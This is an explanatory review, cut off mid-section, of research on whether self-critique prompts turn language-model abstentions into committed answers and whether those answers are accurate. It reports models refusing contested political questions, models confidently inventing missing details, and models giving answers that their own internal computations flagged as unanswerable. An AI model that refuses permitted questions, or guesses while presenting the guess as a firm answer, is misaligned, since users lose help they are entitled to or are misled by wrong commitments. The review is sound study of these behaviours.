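# Does asking a language model to critique itself turn abstention into commitment, and are the resulting answers accurate?

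## What counts as abstaining, committing and being accurate?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most factual questions outright. Sometimes they instead reply that they do not know, refuse, or lay out several views without choosing one, but a follow-up prompt can lead them to give a definite answer. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known computer scientist, and the model replies that it has no reliable record of the date. The user then asks it to review its answer, look for problems and improve it. The model describes its first reply as unhelpful and gives the date as 14 March, even though the second prompt contained no information about the birthday.

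In this fictional exchange, the first reply is an *abstention*, meaning any response that withholds an answer, whether by an "I don't know", a refusal or the choice of an "unknown" option. The date is a *commitment*, meaning a definite answer, right or wrong. It is also a *converted answer* because it replaces an abstention. The prompt in between asks for *self-critique* (some papers write "self-reflection"), in which a model reviews its own answer and then keeps or revises it without outside feedback. The exchange alone doesn't show whether the man was in fact born on 14 March, or whether the critique caused the change, since a second request of any kind might have done the same.

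### Where abstention stops

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and sorts its wording into five kinds. A model may state that it cannot help, dispute the question, give several perspectives without a preference, answer cautiously with a disclaimer about risk, or decline for lack of knowledge or certainty. This definition is broad enough to include cautious answers with disclaimers, which still contain an answer and which a narrower definition would count as commitments. Replies that give several perspectives should be classed separately, as *neutral answers*. On abortion or gun control, such a reply may be what the user wanted, and grouping it with refusals would hide the difference between a model that discusses the question and one that refuses to.

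Hedged answers are also hard to classify. *Know Your Limits* calls a reply that declines and then guesses anyway a "partial abstention". *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses another language model to grade each reply, with instructions that count high uncertainty as abstention. A reply counts as not abstaining only if it answers the question as written without enough caveats. Under that rule, "possibly 14 March, but I am not sure" could well count as an abstention, while a grader that only looks for a date would record a commitment. In that case, a critique that only deleted the hedge would count as a conversion from abstention to commitment in one study and as no change in the other.

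The value of an abstention also depends on the question. Some questions cannot be answered by anyone, and on those Wen and colleagues count abstaining as correct and any other response as wrong. If a critique prompt leads the model to commit to an answer on such a question, the result is therefore always an error. Political and moral questions with no agreed answer have no answer key, so a study can count how often a model takes a side and which side it takes, but the accuracy measures below do not apply.

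### Four things a follow-up prompt can do

A follow-up prompt may ask for a critique, ask for a confidence rating (say, from 0 to 100), or simply repeat the question. It may also remove the option to decline, by demanding a best guess or deleting "unknown" from a list of choices. Answers forced in this way can be fairly accurate. One prompt can do several of these things at once. Any request to critique and revise an answer also gives the model a second attempt, so a fair test needs a comparison in which the model gets a second attempt without the critique. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes a control of this type, in which the user repeats the question word for word after each of three earlier answers.

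Whether self-critique appears to improve accuracy can depend on what it is compared with. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. An answer passed only if a second language model judged it both truthful and informative. The first answers passed 61.0% of the time. Revising them after a critique raised the rate to 73.5%, but so did rewriting them without one, so a second attempt alone was enough to produce the whole gain on these questions. This result comes from one small model, and the wording of the prompt mattered. Another self-critique prompt reached only 65.5% on the same questions, and a prompt that merely asked the model to verify its answer scored 8.0% because the model tended to reply yes or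 no. The pass rate also cannot separate corrected errors from abstentions converted into answers, because "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative and therefore fails, as a false answer does.

Requests for confidence are also combined with other instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for a confidence score, announce payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and add a short list of principles about truthfulness. They had to remove these parts one at a time to see what each did. In the first stage of their evaluation, the model may answer or abstain; in the second, it must give a best guess on every question it abstained on. All the abstentions convert by design, so the conversion rate is uninformative, but the accuracy of the guesses shows whether the model had been holding back mostly wrong answers or declining more or less at random. With a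 critique prompt, both the number of abstentions that convert and the number of new answers that are right can vary.

### Counting right and wrong answers

For *N* questions with known answers, let *C* be the number of correct commitments, *W* the number of wrong ones and *A* the number of abstentions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) defines the main measures from these counts. In a made-up example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions, 48 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 40. After a critique prompt, it answers 30 of those 40, 12 of them correctly. For simplicity, the critique leaves the original 60 answers unchanged in this example.

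| Measure | Formula | Before critique | After critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (*C* + *W*) / *N* | 60% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | *C* / *N* | 48% | 60% |
| Answered accuracy | *C* / (*C* + *W*) | 80% | 67% |
| Wrong-commitment rate | *W* / *N* | 12% | 30% |

The critique raised overall accuracy, since 12 more questions now have right answers, but it lowered answered accuracy. Wrong answers rose from 12 to 30, so a user who takes a definite answer at face value is now wrong a third of the time, up from a fifth. Someone who reads only one of the two measures will miss either the improvement or the loss of reliability.

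Answered accuracy is easy to misread on its own, because a model can raise it by answering fewer questions. Şenol tested a method that makes models answer less often, the reverse of the worked example. The model lists the pieces of information it needs, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. Across eleven models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a threshold of 0.9 raised answered accuracy from 86.9% to 89.7% and cut the wrong-commitment rate from 13.1% to 8.9%, compared with a prompt that made the models reason and then choose. But coverage fell from 100% to 87.6%, and overall accuracy, which is coverage minus the wrong-commitment rate, fell from 86.9% to 78.7%.

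### When answering pays

Whether the trade is a good one depends on what an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, committing to it earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

The expected score for answering is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Any guess with some chance of being right is worth making when *L* = 0, but the chance must be better than even when *L* = 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the same rule with penalties up to 9. At a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

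In the worked example, 12 of the 30 converted answers (40%) are right. At *L* = 0, the score rises from 48 to 60. At *L* = 1, it falls from 36 (48 right minus 12 wrong) to 30. The score stays the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is two-thirds of a point. After the critique, 67% of all the model's answers are right, which is still above the 50% threshold for *L* = 1. But that average includes the old answers, and the decision to convert depends only on the new ones.

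The 40% is an average over all thirty converted answers. Eight of ten might have been right, for example, and only four of the other twenty. A critique that converted only those ten would have raised the score at *L* = 1 from 36 to 42 and left answered accuracy at 80%. So a critique prompt could in principle raise the score even under a penalty, provided that it converts the abstentions where the model's answer is likely to be right.

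Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" would have done.

### Measuring confidence

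There are two common ways to get the probability that the break-even rule requires. *Stated confidence* is the certainty a model reports in words or numbers when asked. *Token-probability confidence* comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. For example, Zong and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which they had for only one of the three models in their main comparison.

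*Calibration error* (ECE, for expected calibration error) measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *n*) × |accuracy<sub>g</sub> − confidence<sub>g</sub>|

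where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of answers in group *g* and *n* the number in all. Go back to the 60 original answers in the example. Suppose the model states 90% confidence on 40 of them, of which 36 are right, and 80% on the other 20, of which 12 are right. The first group has no gap and the second has a gap of 20 points, so the calibration error is one-third of 20, about 7 points.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures something else, namely whether confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

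AUROC = P(conf<sub>right</sub> > conf<sub>wrong</sub>) + ½ P(conf<sub>right</sub> = conf<sub>wrong</sub>)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 60 answers above give 0.71. If the model had stated 80% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, because 48 of the 60 were correct, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. Its confidence would have matched its average accuracy without helping a user decide which answers to trust. Computing AUROC for committed against abstained answers also shows whether a model abstains where its confidence is low.

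A model can have a low calibration error and still give many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has a calibration error of zero if it assigns 0% confidence to each answer.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set *L* at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. When abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, the break-even rule implies that a guess always has the higher expected score, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of guessing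 a birthday. A random date is right one time in 365, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that admits ignorance.

Developers choose and tune models partly by such scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models still guess after training meant to prevent it. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

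Their 2026 article tests the incentive. The researchers had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.61 under plain accuracy and raised it from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost a point. The other three models' scores moved in the same directions, so a team that watched only accuracy would have rejected a change that made all four more reliable. The experiment shows how such a change would fare on a scoreboard. It is plausible, but harder to test, that scoreboards made today's models prone to guess. None of these prompts asked for a critique.

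The article also compares two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and left 2.6% unanswered, so it had higher overall accuracy but more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in its prompt that abstaining would earn nothing, its unanswered share fell to 1.5%. Its right answers rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's share, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. These totals come from separate runs and do not trace individual questions, but the net increase was 5.8 points in right answers and 55.9 points in wrong ones, so about one in eleven of the added answers was right.

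## Does self-critique make models answer factual questions they would have declined?

A direct test would ask a model to critique each of its abstentions and count how many became answers. No published study appears to have done this. Sun came closest. In that study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, then reviewed and revised its answers, and Sun scored both versions. The study doesn't separate abstentions from other answers, so readers have to infer from the scores whether abstentions became answers.

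The judge model marks truthfulness and informativeness separately, and it counts "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative. If critique makes the model answer questions it had declined, the informative share should rise, and the truthful share may fall if the new answers are wrong. The informative share does fall when a model becomes more cautious. With contrastive decoding, which changes how a model picks each word, the informative share fell from 76% at a weak setting to 42% at a strong one, while the truthful share stayed between 84% and 93%.

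Critique and revision raised the share of answers judged informative by only 0.2 points across all 817 questions, with Llama-3.3-70B, the study's original judge. If critique replaced some empty replies with real answers, almost as many other answers must have become uninformative.

Sun reports that 7.5% of first answers to 200 questions (15 answers) were "no comment", but gives no matching count for the revised answers. The first count still roughly limits how much of the improvement could come from answering questions the model had declined. The best critique prompt raised the number of passing answers (truthful and informative) by 25, so even if all 15 "no comment" replies became passing answers, at least 10 of the 25 must have come from questions the model hadn't declined.

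The study also tested TRACE-LD, a small trained add-on that adjusts the model's word probabilities and involves no critique. With it, "no comment" replies fell from 7.5% to 1.0% of the 200 answers, but the pass rate rose only from 59.0% to 59.5%. On the 185 questions that the model had answered without the add-on, the pass rate fell from 63.8% to 61.1%. These figures imply that the add-on produced passing answers to 6 of the 15 declined questions and a net 5 fewer among the other 185. Fifteen questions are too few for a reliable rate, but Sun's data would allow the same calculation for self-critique if someone counted the refusals.

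### Three judges and a larger token budget

Sun also had two other models, Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra, mark the first and revised answers. The table gives the change from first answer to revision, in percentage points.

| Judge | Truthful | Informative | Both | Both, shorter revisions | Both, longer revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.5 | +0.2 | +3.1 | −1.0 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-235B | +3.1 | +4.5 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +4.2 |
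| GPT-6 Astra | −3.4 | −1.0 | −3.9 | 0.0 | −7.4 |

Of the three judges, only Qwen-235B marked clearly more answers as informative after critique. The changes in the other two judges' informative marks could be due to chance. The judges also agree less about which answers are informative than about which are truthful, and the informative mark is where a switch from declining to answering would show up. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge is right.

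The disagreement comes almost entirely from revisions that are longer than the original answers. On the 382 revisions that were shorter, no judge detected a difference. The script allowed 128 tokens for a first answer and 256 for a revision. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stop mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions, and 307 revisions are longer than any first answer. Some of the apparent gain from critique may come from revisions having room to finish their sentences. Sun suggests that a strict judge may penalise longer answers because they contain more claims that could be false, but checking this would require someone to mark each claim.

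In the smaller test of 200 questions, where rewriting alone had matched critique and revision, the model did about as well without a second attempt. It scored 73.0% when prompted to reason step by step before its only answer, against 73.5% for critique and revision. Greater length cannot explain that result, because a version of the prompt with a tight length limit scored 75.0% with answers less than half as long as the ordinary ones. Asking the model to explain its answer afterwards slightly lowered the pass rate. Sun's study therefore gives little reason to think that critique has an effect of its own on TruthfulQA, and no clear sign that it turns many abstentions into answers.

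### Reasoning models abstain less

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before the final answer, and often stop partway through to recheck a step without being prompted to. If this self-checking makes models more willing to commit, reasoning models should abstain less than similar models without reasoning training. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models do abstain less.

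The benchmark combines 20 datasets with about 36,000 questions, some answerable and some not. A question may call for abstention because nobody knows the answer, it rests on a false premise or a personal viewpoint, the answer may have changed since the model's training, or the user left something out. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. For maths and science, the researchers took ordinary test questions and deleted all but the final sentence. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains.

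The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, where s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen on the answerable ones. On unanswerable problems, the reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

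But reasoning training changes much more than the amount of self-checking, and may itself reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved over the first two stages, then dropped after the last, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. The researchers suspect that such rewards teach a model to give a definite answer whatever the question.

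To test the effect of longer reasoning without changing the training, the researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning trace at several points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made the model give a final answer. Accuracy rose with more reasoning, but abstention did not improve on one set of unanswerable maths problems and got worse on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed the same pattern, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A longer trace contains more rechecking but also gives the model more opportunities to invent an assumption, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

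The judge found more expressions of doubt when it read the traces as well as the final answers. But it also found them on answerable questions, especially with s1.1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length. Some of this doubt is therefore probably routine, and a model may be right to ignore it.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and not all reasoning models are reluctant to abstain. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, left most SimpleQA questions unanswered in the comparison by Kalai and colleagues.

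### Problems with the benchmark's labels

Some of AbstentionBench's "unanswerable" questions can be answered. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, ran four of their own models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on the benchmark. They flagged the 3,821 of 35,641 items (about 11%) where all four models made the same decision against the official label. The flagged items are concentrated in a few datasets and make up almost a third of the items in each of two datasets, MediQ (medical questions) and MoralChoice (moral dilemmas).

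Benchmarks can count a reasonable answer as a failure to abstain, for several reasons. The MediQ items keep only the first sentence of a patient's history, which is supposed to make them unanswerable, but one still asks which operation removes the entire breast and lists mastectomy among the options. This may help explain why Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no abstention on MediQ. In MoralChoice, the prompt requires the model to reply A or B and forbids openings such as "I cannot", yet the more ambiguous dilemmas are labeled as requiring abstention. One such item asks whether to help a friend unload a van full of stolen art. All four models chose not to help, and the benchmark marked this as a failure to abstain. In a reading-comprehension set, a question about the number of network technologies before 1973 is labeled unanswerable, although the passage gives the number as about twenty.

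Agreement among four models doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The same team trained all four with the same method, so they may all answer too readily, which would lead them to flag correct labels too. The individual cases are more convincing than the 11% total. When Li and colleagues dropped the two worst sets, MediQ and MoralChoice, a 14-billion-parameter model with standard reasoning training abstained on 51.3% of the questions that called for it, up from 45.2%. So the faulty labels made the models look worse, but this one still failed to abstain on almost half of those questions.

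The audit flagged a smaller share of the maths questions, with 0.9% in GSM8K-Abstain (school arithmetic problems with missing information) and 5.5% in UMWP (a larger set of unanswerable word problems). Reasoning models abstained less on the maths and science sets too, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop in abstention.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models often fail to abstain even when their traces identify that something is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on competition-style maths problems with a flaw, such as a deleted number or an undefined operation. The prompt instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Correct abstention ranged from 17% of the problems for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. In some failures, the model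 invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. In others, it repeated itself without reaching an answer until it hit the 10,000-token limit, which is a failure to abstain but not a commitment.

The researchers then interrupted the failed traces, for example wherever the model wrote "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could now correctly reply that it did not know. They also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct, but that request reveals that the problem has no answer. Better evidence comes from simple classifiers that the team trained on the numbers computed inside each model as it reasoned. By the end of the trace, most of these could tell answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time. The models' internal computations therefore contained the information,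 but it often had no effect on the final reply.

Stopping the reasoning early also made the models abstain more. Dynasor-CoT, a method that ends a trace once the model's intermediate answers agree, raised correct abstention in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 21% to 56%, but accuracy on answerable problems fell from 70% to 63%. Some of the increase in abstention must come from traces that would otherwise have hit the token limit, so the increase overstates how many wrong commitments the method prevented. Still, the result counts against the idea that more checking reliably leads a model to abstain when it should.

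Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that very little training was needed to change this behaviour. They used one problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, which says that the rate drops to twenty cents a minute after the sixteenth minute but omits the initial rate. Their method uses two copies of a model. One gets a two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it is not. The other attempts the problem without any instruction and learns to match the instructed copy's word probabilities on those attempts. The researchers updated the model only ten times and never told it the correct response.

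Before training, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 47.0% of the unanswerable questions in a test that covered maths, history and graduate-level science. The two-sentence instruction alone raised this to 74.8%, and training on the payphone problem raised it to 86.1% without the instruction. The larger Qwen3-8B improved by a similar amount, but for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction worked better than the training. Training also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1% and raised its abstention rate on them from zero to 3.2%. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored had no such benefit for abstention, which suggests that the model learned from the missing information rather than from extra arithmetic practice.

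Li and Gu's result suggests that a model's readiness to commit to an answer can change a great deal while its knowledge stays the same. They did not use a critique prompt, but one might shift that readiness in either direction, depending on its wording. "Check whether the question can be answered" resembles their instruction, whereas "find the problems with your answer and improve it" could lead the model to treat "I don't know" as the problem.

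### Separating critique from everything else

A general instruction to check its work seems to have very little effect on how often a model abstains. Li and colleagues tried six wordings of a prompt that never mentions abstention, including one that asks the model to "double-check" its reasoning and another that asks it to verify intermediate steps. Their 14-billion-parameter model with standard reasoning training abstained on 22.7% of questions with the default wording, 23.0% when asked to double-check and 23.3% when asked to verify. Starting the model's reply with "Let me think step by step" had a larger effect, raising abstention to 26.1%. Recall rose from 45.2% to 51.1%, so most of the added abstentions were appropriate. The comparison is imperfect because the wordings also differ in tone and length, and because the model checks its work before answering rather than after abstaining.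 Still, if self-checking alone pushed models strongly towards commitment, abstention should have fallen, but it rose slightly.

The step-by-step result is the opposite of the AbstentionBench results for longer reasoning, and other work suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares each model's answers to the same questions at lower and higher reasoning levels. More reasoning reduced made-up answers in Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but increased them in GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b showed confirmation bias, building a case for a false answer. A critique prompt usually lengthens the reasoning too, so if an experiment doesn't control for length, a rise or fall in how often the model commits to an answer could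 come from the longer reasoning rather than the critique.

Earlier turns in the conversation also affect abstention. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models answered questions after an earlier turn had stated a claim. When the retrieved evidence was neutral, a confident earlier turn from the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 points in Gemma and 6.7 in gpt-oss, compared with no hint. A user who insisted on the claim raised abstention in some models, by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 in Qwen3.5. The insisting user also asked for confirmation, and the scoring counted "I cannot confirm that" as an abstention, so part of this rise may come from the request rather than the pressure. None of these turns asked for a critique, but they changed abstention by far more than the requests to double-check did.

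In some studies, self-critique can only reduce commitment, because the researchers use it as a filter. One method tested in *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) has a model reflect on the answer it has just given and withdraws the answer if the model judges it false, so it cannot turn an abstention into an answer. An experiment that tests whether critique does so must let the model switch from abstaining to answering as well as the reverse, and must vary one thing at a time. The design of *Beyond Confidence* (2026) could be adapted for this. One group of its prompts only mentions the option to abstain, and others add a request to reflect and give a rating before choosing. Replacing the rating with a critique, and adding a control in which the model makes a second attempt of equal length without a critique, would provide most of the missing test.

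In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed individual abstentions through a second prompt, but that prompt did not ask for a critique. They gave three models true-or-false logic questions that all had an answer, and added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, so many of the abstentions seem to have come from having a third option. When the researchers removed that option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, about 66% of the answers were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

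The researchers also asked the models to explain their abstentions, which is closer to self-critique. The models could attribute an abstention to their own inability or to the question being objectively unanswerable, and they chose the second explanation for 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions. They therefore justified answering "Unknown", even though the questions had answers that they could often find. But neither explanation let a model say that it should have answered, and the models were not prompted to try again.

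## Does self-critique make models take sides on political and moral questions?

Asking a model to reconsider its answer to a contested question does little to make it take sides. Asking it to reason before answering has a larger effect, but this strengthens some models' opinions and weakens those of others. Most of the evidence comes from IBM. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ten models on 20 topics. Fourteen of the topics have two opposing sides, such as pro-choice and pro-life or socialism and capitalism. The other six cover global conflicts and personal preferences about matters such as work and sport. Each model answered all 401 questions five times under each of three prompts, and every question offered both a neutral option and a refusal.

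The direct prompt asks for the letter of an answer and forbids any explanation. The reasoning prompt asks the model to analyse the question first. The self-reflection prompt then shows the model its reasoned answer and asks it to confirm or change it. Because reflection always follows reasoning, the survey can't show how reflection would affect a refusal given without reasoning. The survey also has no control in which the model answers a second time without reflecting.

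Each prompt includes two worked examples. In the self-reflection prompt, one example shows an answer on taxing high earners changing from "yes, slightly" to "yes, significantly", and the other shows an answer of "no opinion" staying the same. The examples therefore show how to strengthen an opinion, but not how to soften one or move from "no opinion" to a position.

### Reasoning changes the answers more than reflection

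Kour and colleagues score each answer on a scale from −1 (full support for one camp) to 1 (full support for the other). Milder opinions score −0.5 or 0.5, and a neutral answer scores 0. Their *non-neutrality index* is the average size of these scores, ignoring the sign:

index = average of |score|

A refusal also counts as 0, so the index is a poor measure of how often a model commits. A model that mildly agrees with every statement commits twice as often as one that strongly agrees with half and refuses the rest, but both score 0.5.

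The table gives the index and a measure of reliability for all ten models. Reliability is higher when a model gives similar answers each time.

| Model | Index: direct | Index: reasoning | Index: reflection | Reliability: direct | Reliability: reasoning | Reliability: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
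| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
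| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The index rose sharply for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. For the first two, the whole increase came with reasoning, and reflection then reversed a little of it. For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning accounted for 0.14 of the 0.16 increase. Llama 3.3 70B and Granite 3.2, which had taken the strongest positions under the direct prompt, became more moderate when they reasoned. As a result, the gap between the most and least opinionated models shrank from 0.43 to 0.25.

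Reflection lowered the index for eight of the ten models and never changed it by more than 0.03. The average index rose from 0.53 to 0.56 with reasoning, then fell to 0.55 with reflection. If the worked example about taxes had any influence, it was too weak to push most models towards stronger opinions.

### What happened to the refusals

According to the paper's appendix, the GPT models refused most often under the direct prompt and far less often under the reasoning and reflection prompts. Most of the other models also refused less under those two prompts. The appendix discusses the two prompts' effects on refusals together, so it doesn't show whether reflection led models to answer any questions they still refused after reasoning.

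The appendix also gives the share of valid answers on each topic. The prompt isn't specified, but the figures fit the direct prompt. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo gave a valid answer 9% of the time and GPT-4o 24%, compared with 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo made no formatting errors under the direct prompt, so the other 91% must be refusals. Its nine valid answers out of 100 all took the strongest pro-choice position. Averaged over the 20 topics, it refused about 40% of the time.

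Qwen 2.5 refused only about 3% of the time on the same average. Its index rose by 0.18 with reasoning, but would have risen by only about 0.03 if all those refusals had become the strongest possible opinions. Most of the rise must have come from neutral answers becoming opinions, or from mild opinions becoming strong ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the drop in refusals could account for the entire rise, so similar increases in the index can reflect quite different changes in behaviour.

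### Are the opinions stable?

Researchers can test whether the new opinions are stable even without an answer key. Kour and colleagues scored each model's reliability from the average gap between pairs of its five answers to the same question, with 1 meaning that all five were identical. Reliability was lower under reflection than under the direct prompt for nine of the ten models, and unchanged for DeepSeek 3. Most of the declines were modest. Qwen 2.5 fell from 0.95 to 0.89, which means that the average gap between two of its answers rose from a fifth of a step on the five-point scale to almost half a step. Llama 3.2 3B's reliability fell the most, and its average gap after reflection was about 0.7 of a step.

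Part of the decline in reliability could come from models refusing less often, because a model that refuses every time has perfect reliability. But Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever refused, and its reliability also fell, from 0.99 to 0.93.

A second measure, which compares a model's answers to different questions on the same topic, improved with reflection for all ten models. This doesn't necessarily mean their opinions became more coherent. The researchers averaged the five runs of each question before comparing questions, so opposite answers to the same question can cancel out and look like a moderate opinion. The measure can also improve because opinions get weaker, since answers closer to neutral have less room to differ.

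Reflection sometimes reversed a model's opinion. Kour and colleagues counted how often it moved an answer by at least half the length of the scale, excluding refusals. The rate ranged from near zero for GPT-4o to 8% for Llama 3.2 3B. DeepSeek 2.5 first disagreed that the main goal of a business should be to maximise profits for shareholders, then strongly agreed after reflection. Granite 3.2 first strongly agreed that the community's well-being matters more than the individual's, then disagreed on the grounds that the answer depends on one's ethical views, which would have better supported a neutral answer.

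In another case, the scoring registers an opinion that the model didn't express. Llama 3.3 70B first answered that it was "extremely concerned" about AI systems using its personal data. After reflection, it chose "not at all concerned", because a machine has no personal data. The model was saying that it had no stake in the question, but the researchers' scale counts the change as a move from one extreme position to the other.

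### Supplied arguments and new roles

Other changes to a prompt can remove refusals and neutral answers much more effectively than reflection did in the IBM survey. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on questions from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against positions in public debates. Five models, including Claude Opus 4, answered questions on all 107 issues. The prompts were neutrally worded but demanded a choice between A and B, and some prohibited neutral responses.

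Claude Opus 4 often refused anyway. It declined 83.3% of the time on gun control, 74.4% on reparations for slavery and 37.8% on abortion, while the other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. When the researchers added equal numbers of arguments for and against, its refusals almost disappeared. Balanced arguments give no obvious reason to prefer either side, so persuasion probably doesn't explain the change. Perhaps Claude treated the prompt as a request to evaluate documents instead of a question about its own politics.

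Arguments also affect which side a model takes. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding one argument in favour cut its opposition to 6.7%. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found the same tendency in conversations. Four models gave an opinion on 62 political statements and then received an argument for or against each one. On a scale from −2 to 2, arguments against a statement moved the average answer by 0.96 to 1.44 points. Kaur also reduced refusals by asking for the model's "correct opinion" instead of "your opinion".

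When a model reasons before answering, its own arguments become part of the text on which it bases the answer. That could explain why the reasoning prompt in the IBM survey had a larger effect than the reflection prompt, since the arguments were already in the text when reflection began. Neither of these two studies tested self-critique, so this is only a plausible link.

A critique prompt also gives the model a new role as the judge of an answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested how much such roles matter by giving five models questions on which people disagree. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As a judge, it compared two short texts arguing opposite sides and could declare a tie. In the debate condition, two copies of the model argued for three rounds before a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.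 The table gives the percentage of neutral outcomes on 100 ProCon questions and 43 moral dilemmas, such as whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would paralyse them but save four others from paralysis.

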